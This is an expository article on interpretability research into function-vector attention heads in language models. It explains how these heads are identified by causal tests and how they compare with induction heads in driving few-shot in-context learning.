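# Function-vector attention heads and what an injected task vector bypasses

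## Background: few-shot prompts, attention heads and interventions on them

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given the text *hot → cold, big → small, early →*, a capable model continues with *late*, although no word in the prompt names the task. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one place in a text to another. Researchers have identified a small number of them, called function-vector heads, that bring information about the task from the examples to the point where the model predicts the answer. The sum of these heads' average outputs, called the function vector, can often make a model perform the task on a prompt with no examples.

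Each pair such as *hot → cold* is a demonstration, and a prompt with several demonstrations is a few-shot prompt. The word *early* is the query input. A token is the unit of text a model works on, such as a word or a piece of one. Every word, arrow and comma in the example counts as one token, for a total of ten. The model predicts the answer at the query position, which is the last token of the prompt, here the final arrow. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, mostly used ten demonstrations, each laid out as a question and an answer.

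Two altered versions of the few-shot prompt serve as comparisons. The zero-shot prompt is just *early →*, which leaves the task open, since the arrow could also call for a synonym or a French translation. The shuffled-label prompt keeps the demonstrations but mixes up their outputs: *hot → small, big → cold, early →*. Its words and layout match the original, so a difference in results between the few-shot and shuffled prompts comes from the pairing of inputs with outputs. A difference between the few-shot and zero-shot prompts could also come from the format, the kind of word that follows an arrow, or the length of the text. The shuffled control is imperfect because, as Todd and colleagues note, a model can guess some tasks from wrong labels. A human reader could probably guess "opposites" from the four words above in any order.

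The usual measure is few-shot accuracy, the share of query inputs for which the model's top prediction is the right answer. This measure is strict for antonyms. The word list that Todd and colleagues started from gave both *difficult* and *complex* as opposites of *simple*, but they kept only one answer per word, so a model that gives the other counts as wrong. "In-context learning" also has a second meaning in the literature. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the fall in a model's prediction error as any text gets longer, measured by comparing the error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. A model can improve in that sense by picking up names, style or repeated phrases, even when the text contains no task. The few-shot sense is the relevant one for function vectors.

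### The residual stream and the layer

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them. The running total at each position is called that position's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and the layers affect one another through what they add to it. The example prompt has ten tokens, so it has ten residual streams.

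A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the state at the last token after layer $\ell$ is

$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of head $j$. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters on which they ran much of their work, has 28 layers of 16 heads, hence 448 heads. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, turns the state at the query position into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For the example prompt, the quantity to watch is the probability of *late*.

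Every head's output is a separate term in this formula, so a researcher can delete one term, swap it for another, or add one that the model never computed. The effect of adding a vector is harder to predict. Modern transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it, in the standard version by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Because of this normalisation and the nonlinear MLPs, the same added vector can have different effects depending on what the stream already holds.

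### Attention queries, keys and values

An attention head works at every position at once; take the final arrow. From the arrow's residual stream $x_i$ the head computes an attention query $q_i = W_Q x_i$. (The attention query has nothing to do with the query input or the query position beyond the shared word.) From the stream at each position $j$, up to and including the arrow itself, it computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$. The better a key matches the attention query, the more weight that position gets:

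$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad a_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_h$ is the head's internal dimension, often 64 or 128, and the matrices $W$ are fixed after training. The head averages the values using the weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one, and $W_O$ maps the result back into the residual stream at the arrow.

If a head at the final arrow puts a weight of 0.45 on *cold*, 0.45 on *small*, and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the other eight tokens, its output is close to an average of what it took from those two positions. The weights alone don't show what information it took. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of positions depends on the attention queries and keys, while the content depends on the value and output matrices. The two are separable, so heads with identical attention patterns can move quite different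 information. A head attending to *cold* may also move something other than the word itself, because by the middle layers the stream there can hold information about other tokens that earlier heads put there, for instance that *cold* is the opposite of the word before the arrow.

Everything the query position receives from the demonstrations has to come through heads like this one. The MLP processes each position independently, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) explains in its review of the architecture, so it can transform what is already at the arrow but cannot bring in information from *cold*. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one. If every attention head in a full-sized model were switched off, the state at the final arrow would likewise depend only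 on the arrow and its place in the text, and would contain no information even about the word *early*. This is why Todd and colleagues looked for what carries the task among the attention heads and not the MLPs.

In these models, each position can also attend only to itself and earlier positions. The states at *hot → cold, big → small* are therefore the same whether *early* or *tall* comes next. Any use of the demonstrations that depends on the query input must happen at *early* or at the final arrow.

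Within those limits, information from the demonstrations can reach the arrow by several routes. A head at the arrow can read it directly from *cold* and *small*. A head at *small* can first read from *cold*, so that the second demonstration already includes some information about the first when a head at the arrow reads it. Or heads at *early* can collect task information, which heads at the arrow then read from *early*, where they must look anyway to get the word whose opposite is needed. The architecture permits all of these routes, and only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses. The demonstration-reading pathway is the whole computation from the demonstration tokens to the task information at the query position.

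### The induction pattern

The best-known mechanism that connects earlier text to a prediction is the induction head. If token A occurred before and token B followed it, then at the next A, the head predicts B. This rule is written [A][B] … [A] → [B], where the arrow means "predicts". After *The cat sat on the mat. The cat*, an induction head raises the probability of *sat*.

Two heads in different layers produce this behaviour. The first copies some information about each token into the next position, so the stream at *sat* contains information about *cat*. The second, the induction head, computes its keys from this information. At the second *cat*, its query matches the key at *sat*, so it attends there and raises the score of *sat*. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by these two properties, prefix matching and copying, and test for them on repeated sequences of random tokens,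 where grammar and meaning cannot help predict the next token.

On the antonym prompt the rule gives the wrong answer. The current token is an arrow, and earlier arrows preceded *cold* and *small*. An induction head that matches on the arrow would attend to those two words and make them more likely. If the query input were *hot*, a head that matches on the last two tokens could find *hot →* and correctly copy *cold*, but only because the answer is already in the prompt. For *early*, copying cannot produce the answer *late* because that word does not occur in the prompt.

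Olsson and colleagues hypothesise a looser version of the rule, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], in which the earlier pair A\*, B\* only has to resemble A, B in some internal space. This version might cover a new word, but something in the model would still have to represent the relation between *hot* and *cold* and apply it to *early*, a step the literal pattern does not contain.

### Ablation, patching and injection

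Attention weights show where a head takes its input from, but not whether its output affects the prediction. To test this, researchers change one internal quantity while the model processes a prompt, recompute everything after it, and measure how the prediction changes.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. For example, an experimenter can record the probability a model gives to *late* after the prompt *hot → cold, big → small, early →*, then set one head's output at the final arrow to zero and measure the probability again. A large fall suggests that the model was relying on the head. However, setting the output to zero can put the network into states that never arise in normal use, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that this can undermine the conclusion. Many experiments instead substitute the head's average output over a set of prompts. An average over many different tasks removes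 what is specific to opposites, while an average over antonym prompts alone would leave most of it in place. A small fall is also ambiguous, because later components sometimes make up for the missing one, which is called self-repair.

Patching replaces an internal state with one recorded on another prompt. For example, we can record a head's output on the intact few-shot prompt, then overwrite the same head's output with it while the model runs on the shuffled prompt *hot → small, big → cold, early →*. If *late* becomes more probable, the head's output carried something that the correct pairing had supplied. Ferrando and colleagues call this denoising. They call the reverse noising, where an output from the shuffled prompt replaces one in the intact prompt. Denoising tests whether one component's output is enough to bring back some of the right answer, while noising tests whether the model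 needs that output. If several heads do the same job, denoising one of them can help even though the model doesn't need it.

An intervention can also replace the entire residual stream at one position, as *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) does. In the running example, their method runs the model on *hot → cold, big → small, tall →*, with *tall* as a dummy query input, and records the state at the final arrow after some middle layer. It then runs the model on *early →* alone and overwrites the state at the arrow, after the same layer, with the recorded one. The method uses a dummy because the arrow can attend to the query input. If the query were *early*, the recorded state might already contain the word *late*, and the patch would then transfer the answer instead of the task.

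Injection adds a vector and leaves the existing state where it is. With a vector $v$ for the antonym task, the state at the arrow of *early →* after layer $\ell$ becomes

$$\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + v$$

The layers up to $\ell$ have run without the vector, so only the later ones respond to it. The stream at *early* does not change, because attention never passes information to earlier tokens. Both points also hold for a whole-state patch. But injection keeps what the arrow had gathered about *early* in the first $\ell$ layers, while the patch erases it, so later heads have to read the word again. Results from the two methods are therefore not quite interchangeable, even where both are loosely called "task vectors".

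### The question about the vector

In October 2023, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues independently reported vectors that make a model perform a task without demonstrations. Todd and colleagues add up the average outputs of a few attention heads and inject the sum, which they call a function vector. Hendel and colleagues instead patch in the whole state at the query position, and call that state a task vector.

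Suppose the model answers *late* to the prompt *early →* with such a vector injected. No head has related *hot* to *cold* or carried anything from *small* to the final arrow, since those words are not in the prompt. The model did that work earlier, on other prompts, and the experimenter extracted the vector from those runs. Information about *early* must still reach the arrow, or stay there if heads have already brought it, and the later layers must still combine it with some indication of "opposite" to produce one particular word.

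Hendel and colleagues write this division as $T([S,x]) = f(x;\mathcal{A}(S))$. $T$ is the model's answer on demonstrations $S$ followed by query input $x$, $\mathcal{A}$ compresses the demonstrations into a vector, and $f$ applies that vector to the input without using the demonstrations again. They point out that the architecture does not guarantee this split, because heads at the arrow can attend to both $S$ and $x$ in every layer. In an ordinary few-shot run, *cold* and *small* stay available to all the layers after $\ell$, and the representation of *early* can also draw on them. Neither is possible in a zero-shot prompt with a vector injected at the arrow, because the prompt contains no demonstrations. It is also unclear how much information a vector must contain to work. A pointer to "opposites" might be enough for a task that was very common in training, but the vector would have to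 carry the rule itself if the rule exists only in the demonstrations.

If the vector works, which steps of processing the demonstrations does it make unnecessary, which does the model still carry out, and what do the demonstrations provide that the vector doesn't?

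## How function-vector heads are identified

A function vector's contents depend on which heads go into the sum. Todd and colleagues chose the heads with a causal test, a form of denoising. They ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels and replaced one head's output at a time with that head's average output on intact prompts for the task. The heads whose replacement most raised the probability of the right answer went into the sum.

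### The causal test

For each task $t$, Todd and colleagues took a set $P_t$ of 100 intact few-shot prompts, each with ten demonstrations, on which the model ranked the right answer highest. They recorded the output $a_{\ell j}$ of every head $j$ in every layer $\ell$ at the query position and averaged it over the set:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

The prompts differ in their demonstrations and query inputs, so averaging mostly removes what a head took from any one prompt, such as the word *early*. The average keeps what the head's outputs on antonym prompts have in common. This may include the task, but it also includes anything else the prompts share, such as the question-and-answer layout, and whatever the head writes in every text.

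They then ran the model on 25 shuffled-label prompts per task. Let $f(\tilde p)[y]$ be the probability the model gives to the right answer $y$ on a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$. (If the answer has several tokens, $y$ is the first of them.) They ran the same prompt again with a single change, setting one head's output at the query position to its average for the task. The change in probability is the head's causal indirect effect, or CIE, on that prompt:

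$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

The later layers run as usual after the replacement, so the effect includes both what the head's output adds directly to the final scores and what later heads and MLPs do with it.

Let $c_t$ be the head's mean CIE over the shuffled prompts of task $t$. The mean of these values over all $n$ tasks is the average indirect effect, or AIE. This is the head's FV score:

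$$\text{FV score} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n}$$

For GPT-J, $n$ was 18. Todd and colleagues included only tasks whose answers need not appear in the prompt, such as antonyms and translation, and only those on which the model with ten demonstrations did better than always giving the most common answer. The heads with the highest scores form the set $\mathcal{A}$, and the function vector for a task is the sum of their averages:

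$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The heads are the same for every task, and only the averages change. For example, GPT-J's antonym and English–French vectors come from the same ten heads.

### An example with three heads

Suppose a model has only three heads, A, B and C, and we test two tasks with one shuffled prompt each. The numbers here are invented. On the shuffled antonym prompt, the model gives *late* a probability of 0.20. On a shuffled prompt about capital cities, with the query input *Peru*, it gives *Lima* a probability of 0.30. Replacing each head's output, one at a time, with its average for the task changes these probabilities as follows.

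| Head | Probability of *late* | CIE, antonyms | Probability of *Lima* | CIE, capitals | FV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.32 | +0.12 | 0.34 | +0.04 | +0.08 |
| B | 0.22 | +0.02 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.31 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

If we keep two heads, they are A and B. For simplicity, let the residual stream have two dimensions. If A's average output on antonym prompts is (2, 0) and B's is (1, −1), the antonym vector is their sum, (3, −1). On prompts about capitals, the same two heads might average (0, 1) and (1, 3), so the vector for that task would be (1, 4).

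Head B's output is part of the antonym vector, even though the head hardly affects antonyms, because the score averages over tasks. Averaging can also exclude a head that matters a great deal for one task. A head that raised the probability of the right answer by 0.30 on one task and did nothing on the other 17 would have an FV score of 0.017, less than a third of the highest score in GPT-J. Todd and colleagues plotted the effects task by task in GPT-J and found that much the same heads had high values throughout, so this is probably a minor problem for the tasks they used. It could matter more for unusual tasks.

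### Number, layers and attention of the chosen heads

The experimenter chooses how many heads to include. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues added heads to the sum in order of score and measured how often the resulting vector produced the right answer on zero-shot prompts. For most of the 18 tasks, the gains levelled off at about ten heads, though more heads continued to help on some tasks. For larger models, they scaled the number roughly in proportion to the model's total number of heads.

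| Model | Total heads | Heads in the vector | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

The count of 100 heads for Llama 2 70B therefore comes from a scaling rule and does not mark a natural boundary inside the model. The highest score is only about 0.053 in GPT-J, 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B, so replacing the best single head raises the probability of the right answer by about five percentage points at most. The sum $v_t$ has a far larger effect than any one head. Injecting it into zero-shot prompts raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%.

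High-scoring heads cluster in the early-middle layers of GPT-J, in layers 10 to 20 of GPT-NeoX's 44, and around the middle of the Llama 2 models, though one of GPT-J's top ten is in layer 24 of 28. Todd and colleagues usually inject the whole summed vector at layer 9 in GPT-J, well before some of the contributing heads would have run. They argue that nearby layers share a vector space, citing earlier evidence that swapping adjacent transformer layers changes little. They also tested adding each head's average output at that head's own layer. The two methods matched on all six tasks with shuffled-label prompts. With zero-shot prompts they matched on most tasks, but the layer-by-layer version was worse on English–French and better on past tenses.

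On few-shot prompts, the top ten heads attend from the query position mostly to the demonstrations' outputs (*cold* and *small* in the antonym example). Todd and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-J on all six tasks they plotted. Induction heads would attend similarly, but only some of the ten also behave as induction heads on random repeated text. The attention pattern doesn't show whether the heads extract the relation between *hot* and *cold* from these outputs or only the fact that the outputs are common adjectives.

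The test replaces outputs only at the query position, so a head at *small* that reads from *cold* gets no score, even if the heads at the final arrow depend heavily on its output. The FV heads are thus the last stage of the pathway that reads the demonstrations, where information is written to the position at which the model makes its prediction.

The shuffled prompt also affects which heads are identified, because it already shows the model the layout and the kind of word to expect. On questions it could answer with intact demonstrations, GPT-J still got 39.1% right with shuffled labels, against 5.5% with no demonstrations. A head that carried only the information "the answer is an English adjective" would write much the same output on intact and shuffled prompts, so it would score close to zero even though the model may need that information.

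The test changes one head at a time, so two heads that work only in combination may both score poorly. Like any denoising test, it also doesn't show whether the model needs a high-scoring head. High scores therefore don't establish that the FV heads alone carry the task.

### The same test with written instructions

A user can also specify a task in words. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) replaced the demonstrations with a short instruction, such as one to give a country's capital, followed by the query input. They looked for the heads whose average outputs on these prompts help the model perform the task. If the FV heads carry the task however it is specified, this search should find the same heads.

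An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so they used three other kinds of uninformative prompt: token sequences sampled from the model itself that were about as probable as the real instruction, passages of ordinary text of similar length and probability, and instructions for other tasks. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote the real instructions after seeing demonstrations, and they kept the five that worked best for each task. The rest followed the original procedure, with 100 prompts for the averages and 25 for the effects. Each head's final score was an average over the three baselines and over short and longer instructions.

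The main comparison covered two sizes of Llama, 3B and 8B, each in a base version trained to continue text and a post-trained version trained further to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues took the top 20 heads for each way of presenting the tasks. The two sets shared 7 heads in each 3B model and 4 in each 8B model. Most of the heads therefore differ, but the overlap is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 among the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average.

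In the best models, injecting the instruction-derived vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. The vectors were much weaker in the base 8B model at the standard injection layer, and they were generally more effective after post-training. The heads identified only with instructions were on average several layers deeper than the demonstration heads in the base models, but at almost the same depth after post-training. The number of shared heads did not change, however, which suggests that post-training strengthens a route for instructions without merging it into the one for demonstrations.

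Davidson and colleagues tested how the heads found with instructions relate to those found with demonstrations by swapping them. They built one vector from the instruction heads' average outputs on demonstration prompts, and another from the demonstration heads' average outputs on instruction prompts. Both did worse than a vector whose heads and averages came from the same kind of prompt, but in most comparisons the first vector's performance dropped less than the second's. The instruction heads apparently play a minor part in reading demonstrations, while the demonstration heads are less useful for reading instructions. Vectors from unrelated heads, or from the lowest-scoring ones, did no better than no vector.

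Part of the difference between the two sets of heads may come from the baselines. A shuffled demonstration prompt still shows ten questions with answers, so the score reflects only what the correct pairing adds. A random passage of text gives no sign that there is a task, so a head could score just by conveying that there is one. Davidson and colleagues found that one of their three baselines picked out somewhat different heads from the other two. They suggest a similar explanation, that an instruction for a different task still conveys that there is some task to do. But the top heads did not differ greatly between their baselines, so the choice of baseline is unlikely to account for an overlap as small as 4 in 20.

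The best demonstration heads also score substantially higher than the best instruction heads, which suggests that the model spreads the reading of instructions over more heads. A list of 20 heads may therefore capture less of how the model reads instructions than of how it reads demonstrations, and the two lists can share few heads even when the full sets of heads involved overlap more. Among the heads on both lists, the average outputs for instructions and demonstrations are more alike in later layers, so the two mechanisms may partly converge there.

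Adding both vectors together usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone, as expected if they carry different information. But in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so some of the gain may come just from adding a larger vector. The FV heads carry what the model takes from demonstrations, and the experiments count against treating them as carriers of a task in general. Davidson and colleagues do not rule out a common representation, which could lie in components their method does not pick out, or in the whole state at the query position that Hendel and colleagues patch.

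### Heads that suppress the right answer

The sum $v_t$ includes only the heads at the top of the ranking, so it leaves out heads with negative scores, such as head C in the invented example. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied both ends of the ranking in three small open Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The tasks were artificial. Each prompt showed four pairs of digits from 0 to 7, each pair followed by the label A or B, and then a fifth pair for the model to label. A hidden rule fixed the labels. One rule, for instance, gave A if the digits added up to more than 7, so that 3,5 had the label A and 1,2 the label B. One family of rules compared the digits or their sum with a threshold, or with each other (Wang calls it hierarchical). The other, called modular, depended on whether the sum was a multiple of 2, 3, 5 or 7. Two families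 in three models made six settings. With only two possible answers, Wang could measure the model's preference as the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one:

$$R(x) = \log p(y_+ \mid x) - \log p(y_- \mid x)$$

Wang selected candidate heads differently from Todd and colleagues. He projected each head's output onto the difference between the two labels' directions in the unembedding matrix. This technique, direct logit attribution, measures how far a head pushes the final scores towards one label by itself, without the later layers. The candidates were the heads whose attribution depended significantly on the order of the demonstration labels and those with the largest attributions in either direction, which came to 20 to 30 heads per setting.

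Each candidate then went through a patching test on pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. Wang transferred the head's output from one prompt to the other along its direct route to the final scores, and measured how much of the difference in $R$ between the two prompts this restored. Heads with a statistically significant effect count as writers if they restored at least 5% of the difference, and as cancellers if they moved $R$ at least 5% the wrong way. The six settings gave 54 writer and 27 canceller assignments. A head that qualified on both rule families in the same model counts twice, so there are fewer distinct heads.

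The heads kept these roles on 500 new prompts per setting. Zeroing the writers' outputs lowered $R$ by 0.25 to 0.99, and zeroing the cancellers' outputs raised it by 0.13 to 0.29. A rise of 0.29 multiplies the odds of the right label against the wrong one by about 1.3. Zeroing the cancellers' outputs also raised accuracy in all six settings, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was in the 410M model on the hierarchical rules, from 54.6% to 61.4%.

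However, these models do the tasks poorly, with accuracy before ablation between 54.6% and 60.8% when chance is 50%. The accuracy results also depend on the kind of ablation. When Wang replaced the cancellers' outputs with their task averages instead of zero, accuracy changed by −0.2 to +7.4 points. The same replacement applied to the writers raised accuracy on the modular rules by 4.0 to 8.8 points, although it lowered $R$ on average. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, whereas $R$ changes on every prompt, so the two can disagree when a model is this close to guessing. The opposing shifts in $R$ are the more robust finding, since they appeared in all six settings under both kinds of ablation.

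Cancellers also read the demonstrations. Writers put 34% to 52% of their attention on the demonstration labels, while cancellers put 9 to 17 percentage points less there and more on commas and spaces. Still, for 20 of the 27 canceller assignments, most of the effect came from the demonstrations and the query rather than the punctuation. In the 410M model, almost all of the negative attribution of the strongest canceller, head 4 in layer 11, came from the labels. When Wang kept this head's attention weights fixed and shuffled which position supplied which value, its negative attribution fell by 82% on the hierarchical rules and 52% on the modular ones. Suppression in this head therefore depends on the content of the examples, much as support does in a writer.

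A head's role can change with the task. When Wang applied the groups from one rule family to the other, writers still supported the correct answer and cancellers still suppressed it. On antonym prompts in the 410M model, however, removing the group that had been cancellers on the hierarchical rules lowered the correct antonym's score by 1.56, so the group was helping there. The same group still suppressed the correct answer on country capitals. The head in layer 11 also slightly supported antonyms and had almost no effect on capitals.

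This evidence doesn't show that the heads in Todd and colleagues' sum include cancellers. Wang did not compute FV scores and leaves the overlap between the two selections as an open question. A head that lowers the right answer's probability on average cannot be an FV head by definition, so the paper's title claims more than its design supports. But because a head's role can change, it could help on most of the 18 tasks, earn a high average score, and lower the right answer's probability on one of them. Its output would still be part of the vector for that task.

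The results also show that removing a whole set of task-related heads can be a misleading way to measure what they do. In the 410M model on the hierarchical rules, removing writers and cancellers together barely changed $R$, although removing either group alone changed it considerably. Someone who ablated only the combined set would wrongly conclude that these heads carry no task information.

### Selecting heads by their departure from average behaviour

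Testing every head in GPT-J by replacement takes 201,600 runs, one for each combination of 448 heads, 25 prompts and 18 tasks. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, choose heads without replacing anything. They estimate what a head would output if it processed the prompt like average text, then look for heads whose actual output differs from that estimate.

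The estimate needs a single pass over a large body of text. From it Adler and colleagues compute two averages for each head. One is $W_{st}$, the average attention that a token of type $s$ pays to a token of type $t$ when $t$ is present, where a type is an entry in the vocabulary, such as *cold* or the arrow. The other is $\boldsymbol\mu_t$, the average content the head takes from tokens of type $t$. For a prompt $X$ that ends in a token of type $s$, and leaving aside repeated tokens, the expected output is

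$$\hat{\mathbf z}_{sX} = \sum_{t \in X} \hat A_{stX}\, \boldsymbol\mu_t, \qquad \hat A_{stX} = \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}$$

The head's deviation on the prompt is $1 - \cos(\mathbf z, \hat{\mathbf z})$, where $\mathbf z$ is its actual output and $\hat{\mathbf z}$ is the average-based approximation, which physicists call a mean field. The deviation is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. A head can deviate because it attends to unusual positions, or because the states at those positions contain unusual information, for instance if the state at *cold* encodes that *hot* came before it.

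The formula depends only on which tokens the prompt contains, not their order. The intact prompt *hot → cold, big → small, early →* and its shuffled version *hot → small, big → cold, early →* contain the same tokens, so the expected output at the final arrow is identical for both. Any contribution of the correct pairing to a head's output must therefore be in the residual $\mathbf z - \hat{\mathbf z}$, the part that the mean field does not predict. This makes the residual a natural place to look for task information.

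Adler and colleagues average these residuals over a task's prompts, select the heads with the largest deviations, and inject the residuals as a function vector. They report accuracy comparable to what they get with heads chosen by causal mediation, the type of test Todd and colleagues use. Once the averages are computed, selecting the heads takes one forward pass, and a single prompt that shows the behaviour can be enough to extract a vector.

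Todd and colleagues add up each head's full average output, which includes whatever the head would write at that kind of token in any text. The mean-field version subtracts an estimate of this background. If the result works about as well, the background is probably not what makes a function vector effective. The comparison also weakens the idea that the FV score picks out a unique set of heads, because different heads can add up to a similar vector, and vectors with comparable accuracy can come from different heads.

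A head can have a large deviation without carrying task information. When Adler and colleagues ranked GPT-2's 144 heads by deviation on ordinary web text, the top twenty included three induction heads and five heads that mainly move information about a token's position. Measuring deviations on a task's own prompts narrows the search, but deviations are still unsigned. Wang's cancellers respond to the demonstration labels just as writers do, so a ranking by deviation could admit both, and the injected sum could include outputs that work against the right answer.

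## How function-vector heads differ from induction heads

Induction heads are defined by where they attend, and FV heads by how their output affects the probability of the right answer. One head can meet both definitions, and some of GPT-J's ten FV heads also follow the induction pattern on repeated random text. Although the two groups are related, experiments that remove each one separately suggest that few-shot performance depends mainly on FV heads in all but the smallest models. The prevailing view used to be that it depended mainly on induction heads.

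### The induction score

The induction score comes from a test on meaningless text. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, draw 50 random tokens and repeat them in the same order, which makes a text of 100 positions. Let $A_{j,k}$ be the weight that the head gives to position $k$ while it processes position $j$. The head's score on one text is

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{50+i,\;i+1}$$

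Position $50+i$ holds the second occurrence of a token, and position $i+1$ holds the token that followed the first occurrence. Summing the head's attention from $50+i$ to $i+1$ over the second half of the text, then dividing by 50, the total attention from those positions, gives a value between 0 and 1. The final score is the mean over 1,000 random texts.

For a sequence of three tokens, the text might be *lamp seven green lamp seven green*. At the second *lamp*, an induction head should attend to the first *seven*. Suppose it gives that token a weight of 0.9. At the second *seven*, it gives the first *green* a weight of 0.7. At the second *green*, it gives a weight of 0.8 to the second *lamp*, the token after the first *green*. The weights add up to 2.4, and the total attention from the three positions is 3, so the score is 2.4 divided by 3, or 0.8. In the full test with 100 tokens, a head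 that spread its attention evenly over the text would score only about 0.014.

The induction score tests only half of Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head. It measures prefix matching but not copying, because it does not depend on what the head writes into the residual stream. The FV score measures the effect of the head's output but not where the head attends.

A head could therefore score well on both the induction and function-vector measures. On the antonym prompt, a head that matches on the arrow attends to *cold* and *small*, and copying those words favours wrong answers. A head with the same attention pattern could instead carry the relation between each of those words and the word before it, which helps the model produce *late*.

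### Early evidence for induction heads

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might perform most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much prediction error falls over a text. They chose this measure because it did not depend on a selection of tasks, and they expected it to correlate with few-shot ability on average.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" takes its main evidence from watching models train. In every model studied with more than one layer, the training loss shows a small bump early on. During this bump, induction heads form and the model acquires most of its in-context learning, as the paper measures it. Changing the architecture so that the bump came earlier or later also shifted when the induction heads formed and when in-context learning improved. In small models, removing the induction heads after training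 greatly reduced in-context learning.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" analysed 34 models and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. It rated the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but correlational for large models. Part of the case for large models was that the measurements changed smoothly with model size, which made a shared mechanism the simplest explanation.

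Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by a version of the induction score and ablated the top 1% or 3%, replacing each head's output with its average on ordinary text. In Llama-3-8B, 1% is about ten of the 1,024 heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

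Most of their tasks used made-up labels. In one, the demonstrations label a letter sequence *Foo* if it repeats two letters, as in X H X H, and *Bar* if it is random. In another, *Foo* marks a fruit followed by an animal, and *Bar* marks a piece of furniture followed by a profession. The test compares only the probabilities of the allowed labels, so chance is 50%. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy in percent with ten demonstrations.

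| Task | Full model | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursive letters (X H H H) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Word categories | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

The 31.6-point drop on repeated letters is the "~32%" in the paper's abstract. Removing 3% of the heads left the model close to guessing on the letter tasks. The effects were smaller in InternLM2-20B, where removing 1% of the heads lowered accuracy on repeated letters from 88.1% to 73.4%.

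Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten demonstrations improved accuracy over a zero-shot prompt on natural-language tasks. In Llama-3-8B, removing 1% of induction heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On one sentiment task, the benefit fell by 113%, so the model did worse with ten demonstrations than with none.

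They also left the heads in place but blocked them from attending to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of the same kind as the current one. In Llama-3-8B this usually reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the heads did, and in InternLM2-20B it reduced accuracy more. The heads therefore need this attention pattern to help with the tasks. But the prompts end in a colon, and the tokens that followed earlier colons are the demonstrations' labels, which is also where FV heads attend. Blocking this attention would disable both heads that copy the labels and heads that extract the task from them.

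Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that experiments of this kind cannot show whether induction heads are the only mechanism involved. They also didn't compute FV scores, so their results don't show how many of the ten or so heads they removed were FV heads.

### The overlap between the two groups

Yin and Steinhardt computed an induction score and a function-vector (FV) score for every head in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They averaged the FV score over 37 natural-language tasks. In each model, they took the top 2% of heads on each score as the induction heads and FV heads. The smallest model has 48 heads and the largest GPT-2 has 1,200.

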